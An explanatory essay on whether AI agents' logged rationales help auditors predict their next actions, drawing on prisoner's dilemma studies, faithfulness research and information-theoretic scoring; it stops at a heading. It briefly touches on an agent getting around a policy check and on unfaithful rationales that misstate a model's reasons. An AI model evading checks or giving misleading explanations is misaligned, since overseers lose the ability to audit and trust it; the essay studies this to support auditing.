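# Do AI agents' stated reasons help auditors predict their next actions?

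## What an agent's log records and what an auditor wants from it

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. Ordinary computer code called a harness builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps the model looping through its task without a person guiding each step, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The system can also keep a log of what the agent observed, what it did and any text it wrote about its actions. An auditor outside the system reads this log to judge how the agent behaves.

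Many logs now include a rationale for each action, meaning any text in which the agent gives its reasons. An auditor predicting the agent's next action can use these rationales or extrapolate from past actions alone. It is not obvious that using the rationales gives a better prediction.

A repeated game shows why. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Defecting pays more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but over many rounds it invites retaliation. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs in seven tournaments that set models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against classic strategies, and they collected a short rationale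 for each of nearly 32,000 moves. An invented match in the same format might leave this log after three rounds:

| Round | What the agent saw | What the agent wrote before moving | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No earlier moves | "There is no history yet. Opening with cooperation could build trust. I will cooperate." | Cooperate |
| 2 | Round 1: both cooperated, 3 points each | "The other player cooperated, so this looks stable. I will cooperate again." | Cooperate |
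| 3 | Round 2: both cooperated, 3 points each | "They may cooperate whatever I do. I may test them by defecting next round. For now I will cooperate." | Cooperate |

Before round 4, an auditor who has only the moves sees three cooperations and predicts a fourth. An auditor who also reads the rationales has some reason to expect a defection, but it is hard to say how much. "May" commits the agent to nothing, and the auditor cannot tell from three rounds whether this agent does what it announces. Even the word "test" is ambiguous. One OpenAI agent in the real tournaments wrote that "it may be worth testing if they will cooperate again", and then announced that it would cooperate.

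### Why the reasons are in the log

Auditing is mostly about what an agent has already done. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish after an agent has acted: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper calls this work auditing. Auditability is the system property that makes it possible, and accountability is its purpose.

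Their running example is an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. Suppose the log shows the database query and the sent email but omits that a policy check blocked a first draft and that a person approved the second. The auditor then cannot tell an ordinary run from an attempt to get around the check. The missing entries are events, and Nian and colleagues want the log to record actions such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handoffs between agents. An auditor could answer many of the questions on their list without reading any stated reasons.

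Other recommendations go further. After an international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, experts from 13 countries set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability. They want authorised parties to be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions as well as its actions, so they advise developers to log reasoning alongside inputs, tool calls and outcomes, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its choices. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act more narrowly requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

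In each case, developers store the text to reconstruct what happened. Someone who wants to use it to forecast an agent's next action needs separate evidence that it helps.

### A trace, a decision and a justification

The rationale in round 3 of the example includes a stated decision, "For now I will cooperate," which names the move. The sentences before it give reasons. Because the agent wrote them before moving, they form a reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought.

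Suppose an operator asks the agent after round 3 why it cooperated, and it answers that long-term trust works best. This is a post-hoc justification, a rationale written after the agent has chosen the action. It sounds sensible, but it leaves out the one remark that might have helped an auditor predict the agent's action in round 4.

Payne and Alloui-Cros told their agents to give their reasoning first and then a single letter for the move. Because the rationales were written before the moves, they count as reasoning traces, although the paper also calls them justifications. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the text also influenced the moves, which the order alone doesn't establish. Their best evidence comes from matches with a 75% chance of ending after every round, where a Gemini agent put the expected length at four rounds instead of the correct 1.33 and then cooperated for the sake of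 the long run. This was the only cooperation in a coded sample of 148 Gemini moves from that tournament. The move fits the mistaken calculation, which suggests that the reasoning influenced it. But this is only one case, and a model already leaning toward cooperation could have produced a calculation to justify it.

The statistical evidence that rationales steer moves is weaker. In the longer games, agents cooperated less often when their rationales discussed the opponent. That could happen because the rationale steered the move, or because something else determined the move and the rationale matched it. Telling these apart takes experiments designed to detect rationalization, in which an agent gives plausible reasons that did not produce its choice.

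Other studies combine text written before the answer with text written after it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for single decisions with explanations, randomised whether the answer or the explanation came first, and pooled both orders in their main results. They analysed reasoning traces separately and drew the same conclusions.

A log can contain only the reasoning that a model's provider makes available. Anthropic tells developers that its Claude models return a summary of their thinking, never the raw chain of thought, and that many models return an empty thinking field by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking* documentation, developers get only the final output unless they switch on thought summaries. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of predicting the outcomes of agents' runs, could examine reasoning traces for only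 one of its three models because the other two did not expose any.

A field labelled "reasoning" may hold a full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or nothing. Many studies relevant to forecasting use full traces from models that expose them. Their findings may not carry over to summaries or after-the-fact explanations, and a result is hard to use unless it is reported with the kind of text the study used.

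### This move and the next one

An auditor can use a rationale to predict either the action it was written for (same-step prediction) or a later action (next-step prediction). In the example, using the round 3 text to predict the round 3 move is same-step prediction, and it is trivial because the text ends by stating that move.

Predicting an agent's action from its full trace stays easy when the final sentence is less blunt. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University and MQube Cognition, reports on 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma played by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers split each trace into sentences and, after each one, measured the probabilities the model gave to each type of opponent and to each move. The probabilities for the opponent's type often settled early. They settled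 29% of the way through the trace against a player who always defects, but 88% of the way through against one who copies the model's last move. The probabilities for the model's own move settled at a median of 98% of the way through. The decision is therefore in the last few sentences, which an auditor with the whole trace can read.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested the link between trace and action by swapping traces. Their agents had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Mouseli and Moayedi prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model reason about each, and then gave it the reasoning written for the other. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. It moved the file in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked. With the reasoning held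 fixed, changing the history changed whether the file moved in at most two pairs. The action followed the text just above it, even against the facts. (A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved much the same on these pairs, but a swap changed little once the lock had changed during the episode.)

Same-step prediction is useful because a monitor that reads the trace before the harness carries out the action can still stop it. But a good score mostly shows that the predictor can find the decision in the text. It is weak evidence that the auditor has learned how the agent behaves. Predicting the action at the next step is a harder and better test of that.

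Between one action and the next, the agent receives a new observation and usually reasons again. It may also lose its earlier reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that the standard chat formats of both their models delete earlier reasoning from the prompt by default. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the prompt for each move contained the rules, the chance of the match ending and the history of moves, and the agent had no other memory. An agent in such a setup would reach round 4 without access to its own remark about a test, though the auditor could still read it. If the agent did defect, it would be because the same situation had led it to the same idea again.

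Agents do not always follow old text that stays in the prompt, either. Mouseli and Moayedi took cases in which an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced an event that locked it. With its earlier notes in the prompt, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it did not reason again, and in 21 when it reasoned again first. This suggests that the better an agent responds to new events, the less its last rationale may help a forecaster predict its next action. The evidence comes from two small models in one small environment, and Mouseli and Moayedi did not test whether an outside reader could predict the agent's actions.

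A rationale helps predict an agent's next action only if it reveals something that lasts, such as a rule the agent keeps applying or a view of its opponent that it would form again from the same history. The rationale must also reveal something the past actions do not already show, so the measure of interest is how much more accurate forecasts are with rationales than without them.

### A true reason and a useful one

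Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale describes what actually produced the action. Mayne and colleagues test it through prediction, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on similar inputs. This is a sensible way to measure faithfulness, because nobody can directly check the true cause of a model's choice. Still, a rationale can be true without being useful, or the reverse, so an auditor needs to know which of the two a result is about.

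If an agent writes "I copy the other player's last move" and its moves really do come from that rule, the reason is faithful, and an auditor can use it to predict the next move once the other player's last one is known. Another agent might defect in round 6 because the organisers have announced that only this round pays double, and give that as its reason. That reason is also faithful, but it doesn't help the auditor predict the agent's move in round 7.

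A third agent starts to defect around round 10 of every match because long histories make it defect. From round 9 on, it writes that the other player "has become hard to read", although the other player has not changed. This explanation is false, but an auditor who has seen the phrase in earlier logs can use it to predict the defection a round ahead. The signal is useful but fragile, because the stated reason doesn't cause the defections, and a new prompt or model version could break the link between them without warning.

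In the remaining case, the stated reason is neither faithful nor predictive, and Mayne and colleagues report an example. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved. The stated principle therefore probably did not determine the first choice, and a reader who trusted it would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

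### What people report about their own choices

Psychologists encountered this problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier experiments and added small ones of their own. In each one, researchers changed something that might influence a choice, checked whether it did, and asked people why they chose as they did.

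In one experiment, 52 passersby picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. In another, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the target answer. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

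Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they judge what would plausibly cause such a choice rather than remembering how they decided. They make this judgment using theories they share with everyone around them. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the reasons they give without having had the experience.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this in an experiment that the paper reports. Subjects read a long job application in which five details varied, among them the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would sway their own judgments. The two groups' answers correlated at between .77 and .99. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the subjects' reports had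 almost no correlation, or a slightly negative one, with the true effects. For intelligence, the subjects' reports correlated with the true effects at .94 and the outsiders' guesses at .98.

The intelligence rating is the most relevant result for reading an agent's log. The subjects' reasons for that rating were accurate, but they would have added nothing to a forecast because an outsider could have supplied them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard for self-knowledge, under which a report counts as evidence only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation. Applied to agents, this standard tests for privileged access, which is information an agent has about itself that an observer with the same record lacks.

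How far this precedent applies is debatable. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, though they admit they were bad at guessing which details would matter. They also concede that some of the stocking buyers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Their subjects explained their choices seconds or minutes afterward, so the results apply most directly to post-hoc justifications. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask anyone to describe their thinking in the middle of a decision, which would have been closer to a reasoning trace.

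## Forecasting the next action from behavior alone

An auditor who reads an agent's rationales and correctly predicts 95% of its moves may have learned nothing from the rationales. If the agent cooperates in 95 rounds out of 100, always predicting "cooperate" is just as accurate. Comparing the auditor's predictions with a weak forecast therefore overstates how much the rationales help.

A fair comparison needs a strong behavior-only baseline, which forecasts the next action from past actions and observations without any rationales. The auditor may use everything the agent saw, including the payoffs and the other player's moves.

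### Counting and copying

Suppose the agent from the earlier prisoner's dilemma has now played many short matches. Two letters describe each round, with the agent's own move first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the other player defected. This invented log gives the agent's behavior after each outcome:

| Last round | Share of rounds | Agent cooperates next | Best guess | Guess is right |
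|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 50% | 95% | Cooperate | 95% |
| CD | 20% | 20% | Defect | 80% |
| DC | 10% | 60% | Cooperate | 60% |
| DD | 20% | 10% | Defect | 90% |

The simplest baseline always guesses the agent's most frequent action, which is to cooperate. This is right in 59.5% of rounds (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10). Guessing that the agent will repeat its last action is right 73.5% of the time. That works well after CC and DD but badly after CD, when the agent usually retaliates.

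A memory-one rule predicts the next move from both players' last moves. It picks the most likely move in each row of the table and is right 87.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90).

If a predictor that also reads the rationales gets 89% right, the rationales seem to add 29.5 percentage points over the crudest baseline, but they add only 1.5 over the memory-one rule. The larger figure is misleading because a rationale in a game like this often mentions what just happened, which the log already records. For example, a predictor can work out how the last round went from "They defected, so I should protect myself".

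In this example, the memory-one guesses match a simpler rule, that the agent copies the other player's last move. The four probabilities are still useful because they show how confident to be in each guess. Rounds after DC are only a tenth of all rounds but account for 4 of the 12.5 points of error, so they are a good place to check whether the rationales contain anything that behavior doesn't reveal.

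A memory-one rule consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Several famous strategies have this form. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after CC and DD, and Forgiver cooperates after everything except CD.

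### How regular the models' play is

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured these five probabilities directly. Their prompt described the game with neutral labels, L for cooperating and R for defecting, and used the same payoffs as the earlier example. It then gave the outcome of the previous round and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The researchers put each situation to each model 50 times and counted how often it cooperated:

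| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After CC | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| After DC | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| After DD | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |

In 18 of the 25 cells the model gave the same answer all 50 times. Claude played Forgiver exactly, and GPT-4o played Grim.

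Always guessing "cooperate" would have been right in 62.4% of these trials. One rule for all five models, built from their pooled answers, would have been right in 80.3%, and a separate rule for each model in 92.8%. Knowing the situation adds about 18 percentage points of accuracy, and knowing which model is playing adds another 12.5.

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because the rules were scored on the same answers used to define them. Pal and colleagues also made repetition more likely by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, to zero for every model except GPT-5. An agent running at a higher temperature or reading a long history could behave less consistently.

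The models behaved even more uniformly when they played each other for ten rounds. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 ever defected, always in the last round. Always guessing "cooperate" would have been right for 98% of the moves in those fixed-length games but would have missed every defection. An auditor probably cares most about the defections, so average accuracy isn't enough to judge a baseline by.

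One round of memory can also be too little. When the prompt described the last two rounds, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. Capturing this requires a memory-two rule, which has 21 probabilities instead of five and takes a much longer log to estimate.

### Inferring what the agent values

A table of past responses can't forecast what an agent will do in a game with different payoffs. Auditors can try to forecast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what the agent appears to value. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains that the method uses demonstrations of behavior to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The auditor then assumes that the agent will keep pursuing the same rewards.

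To turn values into a forecast, the auditor needs a rule for how the agent chooses. The usual one is the softmax formula, also called a Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β · V(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · V(s, b))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and V(s, a) is the value the agent seems to place on taking a in s. The sum runs over every available action b. β describes how consistently the agent picks the action it values most. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at a very high β the agent almost always picks its most valued action. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the logged actions most probable.

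With two actions, the forecast depends only on the difference between their values. The example agent's 95% cooperation after CC means that β times this difference is 2.9 in favor of cooperating, while its 60% cooperation after DC means that the product is only 0.4. If the auditor fits a separate value for every situation, the formula reproduces the memory-one table. It is more useful when the values depend on features that many situations share, such as the agent's own expected points and the other player's, because the auditor can then forecast the agent's actions under payoffs it has never faced.

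That forecast will be accurate only if the agent responds to incentives, and not all models do. Pal and colleagues ran a version of the game in which mutual cooperation was worth 10 points, and they varied the gain from defecting between 0 and 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as the gain grew. Claude played Forgiver at every value below 10, and kept playing it when the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 1% to 50%. An auditor forecasting from rewards would probably have expected Claude to become less cooperative, while a fixed table of its past responses would have given the right forecast.

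The method also needs a lot of data. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that inverse reinforcement learning often overfits to particular environments because it tries to learn what an agent would do in every possible state. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted at best 45.2% of a grid-world agent's held-out moves, each of which could go in one of four directions. They also used the model's internal activations, which an outside auditor usually cannot see.

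Forecasting requires less data if the values come from a theory and only the consistency of choice is fitted. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) did this in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* with groups of 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each round, two neighboring agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Under a rule called fictitious play, an agent values each letter by how often its recent partners chose it. If three of its last five partners chose P and two chose J, P is worth 40 points on average, J is worth 10, and every other letter is worth −50. With β at 0.05, the softmax formula gives P a 76% chance, J 17%, and each remaining letter less than 1%.

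Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices far better than chance, even while many letters were still in use. It also fitted better than a rule under which agents repeat whatever has worked for them. The accuracy scores are slightly inflated because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a prediction as correct whenever the agent's choice was among several options tied for best. Such ties are common when histories are short. Fictitious play was also ahead on a stricter measure, the probability it assigned to the letter the agent chose. The prompt told the agents not to explain their choices, so the predictions relied on behavior alone.

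Jha and colleagues suggest describing an agent's routine as a computer program instead. A language model writes many short programs that could have produced the observed actions. The method gives more weight to programs that are shorter and reproduce those actions better, then combines the most likely ones to forecast the next action. In grid worlds and a simulated household, its forecasts were up to 50% more accurate than those of the alternatives, which included imitation learning and asking a language model for the next action directly.

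### Learning from other agents

A newly deployed agent has a short log, but an auditor may have long logs from other agents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well knowledge of one model transfers to another. Four models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 scripted bots, producing 90,000 moves per model. The study's predictors used only past moves and results.

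All the fitted predictors did much better than assuming random play, which gives each move a probability of one third. The best were short programs found by an automated search. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, these programs predicted moves better than a neural network did. They were also nearly interchangeable. After the researchers refitted its numerical settings, a program found for one of these models predicted the other two with a loss of at most 0.017, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333. The program for GPT OSS 120B, an open model that played much worse, transferred poorly, as did a program fitted to human players. Logs from other agents are therefore most useful when those agents behave like the one under audit.

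Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, built a predictor that combines other agents' logs with a few games from the agent in question. They used two kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay usually makes the money worth less.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for one item. Each has a private value for it, which the other side may or may not know.

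Agents in both games can send a free-text message with each offer. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will accept the current offer and what the agent will offer next.

The source agents were 13 models from six providers, all given the same instructions, which together had played about 62,000 games. The target agents, which the predictor had never seen, were 91 entries from a university hackathon. They all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but differed in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The test is demanding because the predictor has to go from agents that differ in their underlying model to agents that differ in what people built around it. The 91 targets are not fully independent, because they came from 34 teams and each team's revised entry counted as a new agent.

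For each target, the predictor received K complete earlier games, with K at 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Every decision became one row in a table, and a pretrained model for tabular data predicted new rows from up to 3,000 rows of source decisions plus the target's own. Each row could include four kinds of information:

- **Game state:** the rules, the round number, the current offer and up to five earlier rounds of offers and responses.
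- **Dialogue:** a compressed numerical summary of the messages.
- **Observer:** the internal state of a small language model that had read the game state and dialogue. The researchers discarded this model's own answer and kept only the numbers from its middle and later layers.
- **Identity:** a marker for which agent made the decision.

Shapira and colleagues scored the accept-or-reject forecasts by AUC. This is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen rejected one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The results at K = 16, with Gemma-2-2B as the Observer, were:

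| What the predictor used | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Game state only | 0.756 | 0.827 |
| Game state and identity | 0.796 | 0.779 |
| Game state, identity and dialogue | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Game state, identity and Observer | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| All four | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Identity and dialogue, no game state | 0.583 | 0.621 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |

Shapira and colleagues mainly compare their full model with a version that lacks the Observer. The full model beat that version by 4.0 points in bargaining and 4.9 in negotiation when it used the best Observer for each game. In negotiation, a different small model did better than Gemma, with a score of 0.852.

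For an auditor, the more important comparison is with the predictors that use no text. In bargaining, the best of these scored 0.796. Adding the dialogue summary did not improve that score, but adding the Observer raised it by almost 4 points. In negotiation, the game state alone scored 0.827, higher than the version with dialogue and identity and level with the full Gemma model. Against this game-state baseline, the best Observer's advantage shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.5. A baseline with more inputs isn't always stronger, so an auditor should try several and keep the best.

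Even the Observer's gain may come from a better summary of the offers and rules rather than from the text, because the Observer reads the game state as well as the messages. Telling which explains the gain would require an Observer that sees the game without the messages.

The results for the next offer were similarly mixed. In bargaining, the Observer cut the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. In negotiation, the version without it already explained about 86% of the variation in a typical agent's offers, and adding the Observer brought no clear improvement. Asking Gemini directly produced poor numerical forecasts in both games. That may be weak evidence about newer models, especially as the researchers switched off Gemini's thinking for the main comparison. In a small pilot with thinking on, its accept-or-reject forecasts improved in bargaining and got worse in negotiation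 at K = 16.

The agents wrote these messages for the other player, often to win a better deal, and not as private rationales. When the task is to predict whether a target will accept an offer, much of the dialogue is the other player's sales pitch. So the study can't show whether an agent's own stated reasons would help predict its actions. It shows that a predictor can do well without text on agents it has barely seen, and that adding text may then improve its predictions by only a few points.

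### Where past behavior runs out

Behavior-only forecasts are weakest when the history is short. In the log from the first example, only two moves follow a round of mutual cooperation, and both cooperate. A common cautious estimate adds one imaginary case of each action, which puts the chance of cooperation in round 4 at 75%. With 95 cooperations in 100 such cases, the same method gives 94%. Rare situations take longest to learn. If DC made up a tenth of rounds, a 20-round log would contain only about two cases of it. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, the best predictor scored 0.666 with no games from the target and 0.831 with 16.

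An auditor who recognizes a familiar strategy can predict an agent's next action after fewer observations. Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on games between scripted strategies, then used them to identify the strategies behind language models' play. The four candidates were tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, always cooperating and always defecting. But three rounds of mutual cooperation fit the first three equally well. All three also predict cooperation in round 4, and they differ only after someone defects.

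Even a long log of past actions may not predict what an agent will do in a new situation. Pal and colleagues changed the models' strategies by adding single sentences to their prompt. After the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude defected in all 250 trials. The rule that had described its moves perfectly before would have been right in only one of the five situations, the one where the other player had just exploited it. A smaller change affected Llama, which had cooperated in 49 of 50 trials after exploiting the other player. When the prompt mentioned a 1% chance of the game ending after each round, it cooperated in none of the trials in that situation. An auditor who could see the prompts would know that they had changed, but couldn't tell from past moves what effect the change would have.

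An agent can also change its plan while the situation stays the same. The agent in the first example would do this if it acted on its remark about testing the other player. Jha and colleagues give another example of a plan that actions don't reveal. A household robot that picks up a toy may be tidying toys into the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room, and its actions fit both plans until it puts the toy down. An auditor could tell which plan it was following earlier if the robot stated its plan and stuck to it.

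Finally, some play may be random. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose each move with equal probability, and nobody can predict such a player's moves correctly more than a third of the time on average. Forecasts that give probabilities face a similar limit. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had a language model forecast the results of rock-paper-scissors matches. They note that one standard measure of error stays above zero even for a perfect forecast, unless the outcome is certain. The remaining error is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

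An auditor who sees only behavior often can't tell whether an agent is acting randomly or for a reason missing from the action log. GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 trials after exploiting the other player, so a memory-one rule, which uses only the previous round, can predict those moves little better than a coin toss. A rationale written a round earlier could improve the forecast considerably if the choice depends on something the agent has already put into words, such as a plan to make amends, but it can't help if chance decides each move.

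## Adding the rationales and measuring what they contribute

An auditor can measure what an agent's rationales contribute by forecasting the same actions twice, first from behavior alone and then with the agent's earlier rationales added. If nothing else changes, any difference between the forecasts beyond chance comes from the added text. Showing that the difference comes from the reasons in that text is harder, because a rationale also repeats the history, has a recognizable style and sometimes states the next move.

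### Running the test

The auditor needs a log that covers many episodes, such as complete matches or tasks. The test then has six steps:

1. Set some whole episodes aside for scoring and use the rest to build the predictor.
2. Fix the predictor's model, prompt and settings before looking at the held-out episodes.
3. Cut a held-out episode just after an observation. Hide the agent's next action, the rationale it wrote for that action and everything later.
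4. Have the predictor give each possible action a probability, using only the earlier actions and observations.
5. Repeat the forecast in a fresh session with the earlier rationales added.
6. Reveal the true action, score both forecasts and move the cut one step later.

This is next-step prediction only because the rationale for the next action is hidden. The auditor should also remove anything else that reveals what happens later, such as a final score or a summary written after the run.

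Holding out whole episodes stops the predictor from learning the quirks of a match it will be scored on. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) went further in *ALMANACS*. They built yes-or-no questions by filling blanks in templates, and kept some of the phrases out of the training questions so that a predictor couldn't succeed just by interpolating between familiar cases. An auditor of a game-playing agent could similarly hold out certain opponents or payoffs.

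The predictor's training must also prepare it equally well for inputs with and without rationales. If it was trained only with rationales, it may forecast badly without them just because the input is unfamiliar, which would make the rationales seem more useful than they are. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* by randomly dropping either the question or the explanation during training. Another solution is to train two copies of the predictor, one for each kind of input.

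Even then, the predictor's forecast without rationales may be weaker than a simple memory-one rule, in which case the gain from adding rationales will again look too large. One remedy is to include the memory-one forecast in the predictor's prompt both with and without the rationales.

How much explanations help depends heavily on the predictor. Of the five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used, the weakest was right 65.0% of the time without explanations and gained 11.9 percentage points from them. The strongest started at 79.4% and gained 4.8 points.

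### The quantity behind the test

Let A be the agent's next action, B its behavior so far (including what it observed) and R its earlier rationales. The auditor wants to know the conditional mutual information between A and R given B:

I(A; R | B) = H(A | B) − H(A | B, R)

H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability introduced earlier, in bits. The formula starts with the auditor's uncertainty about the next action when they know only the behavior, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when they also know the rationales.

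The invented agent from the memory-one table cooperates 95% of the time after mutual cooperation, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about its next action. After exploiting the other player, it cooperates 60% of the time, which leaves 0.97 bits, nearly as much as a coin toss. The average over all rounds is 0.48 bits, which is the most uncertainty that rationales can remove.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies the same quantity to same-step monitoring, with the prompt in place of B and the agent's current output in place of A. The result can be completely different when the target is one step later. For example, the agents in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments never saw their old rationales, so their next moves depended only on the history and chance. Earlier rationales would not improve the predictions of an observer who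 knew exactly how such an agent responded to every history, so the conditional mutual information would be zero.

A real auditor doesn't know how the agent responds to every history, so the rationales can help by revealing a rule that the auditor would otherwise need hundreds of rounds to infer. How much they help therefore depends partly on the predictor.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence explicit. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the original text but is of no use to a reader who can't decrypt it. They define usable information, or V-information, relative to a set V of predictors. H_V(A | B) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve from B, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually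 happened. The usable information in the rationales is then:

I_V(R → A | B) = H_V(A | B) − H_V(A | B, R)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the conditional mutual information. With a limited predictor it can be larger or smaller, because the log loss of an imperfect forecast equals the true entropy plus a penalty for how far its probabilities are from the right ones. The measured difference is therefore the conditional mutual information, plus the penalty without rationales, minus the penalty with them. A poor baseline inflates the result, and a predictor that makes poor use of the rationales reduces it.

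### Scoring the difference

Suppose the auditor holds out 20 matches and scores ten rounds in each, skipping the opening round because no rationale precedes it. The memory-one rule predicts 175 of the 200 moves correctly. Adding the rationales raises that to 181, correcting 12 of the rule's 25 errors and introducing 6 new ones.

The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

Simulatability gain = accuracy with rationales − accuracy without = 90.5% − 87.5% = 3 percentage points

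Three points is a bigger achievement when the baseline is at 87.5% than when it is at 50%, because there is less left to gain. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

The rationales removed a net 6 of 25 errors. An NSG of 100% means that every forecast with rationales was right, zero means no improvement, and a negative value means that the rationales made the forecasts worse. The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the baseline had forecast 196 moves correctly, one more correct forecast would have produced an NSG of 25%.

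Both measures ignore confidence. Suppose the agent has just exploited the other player, and the baseline gives cooperation a probability of 0.6. The agent's last rationale included "I should make up for this", so the predictor raises the probability to 0.8. The agent cooperates. Both forecasts favored cooperation, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log-loss gain registers the improvement:

Log-loss gain = log₂(0.8) − log₂(0.6) = 0.415 bits

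The auditor averages this difference in log probability over all scored actions to estimate the usable information in the rationales. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) used the same difference to score rationales individually, which shows the auditor which ones are useful.

If the agent had defected instead, the probability on the action it took would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, adding one bit to the log loss. Raising the forecast to 0.8 improves the average score only if the agent cooperates in more than about 71% of such cases. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so predictors get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

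Log loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily. Lowering the probability of the true action from 0.5 to 0.01 adds 5.6 bits of loss, enough to cancel 13 gains of 0.415 bits. Because language models' probabilities can be badly calibrated, Hase and colleagues scored whether answers were right or wrong instead of scoring probabilities. An auditor can first calibrate the predictor's probabilities on the training episodes, then report both accuracy and log loss.

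### Whether 200 rounds are enough

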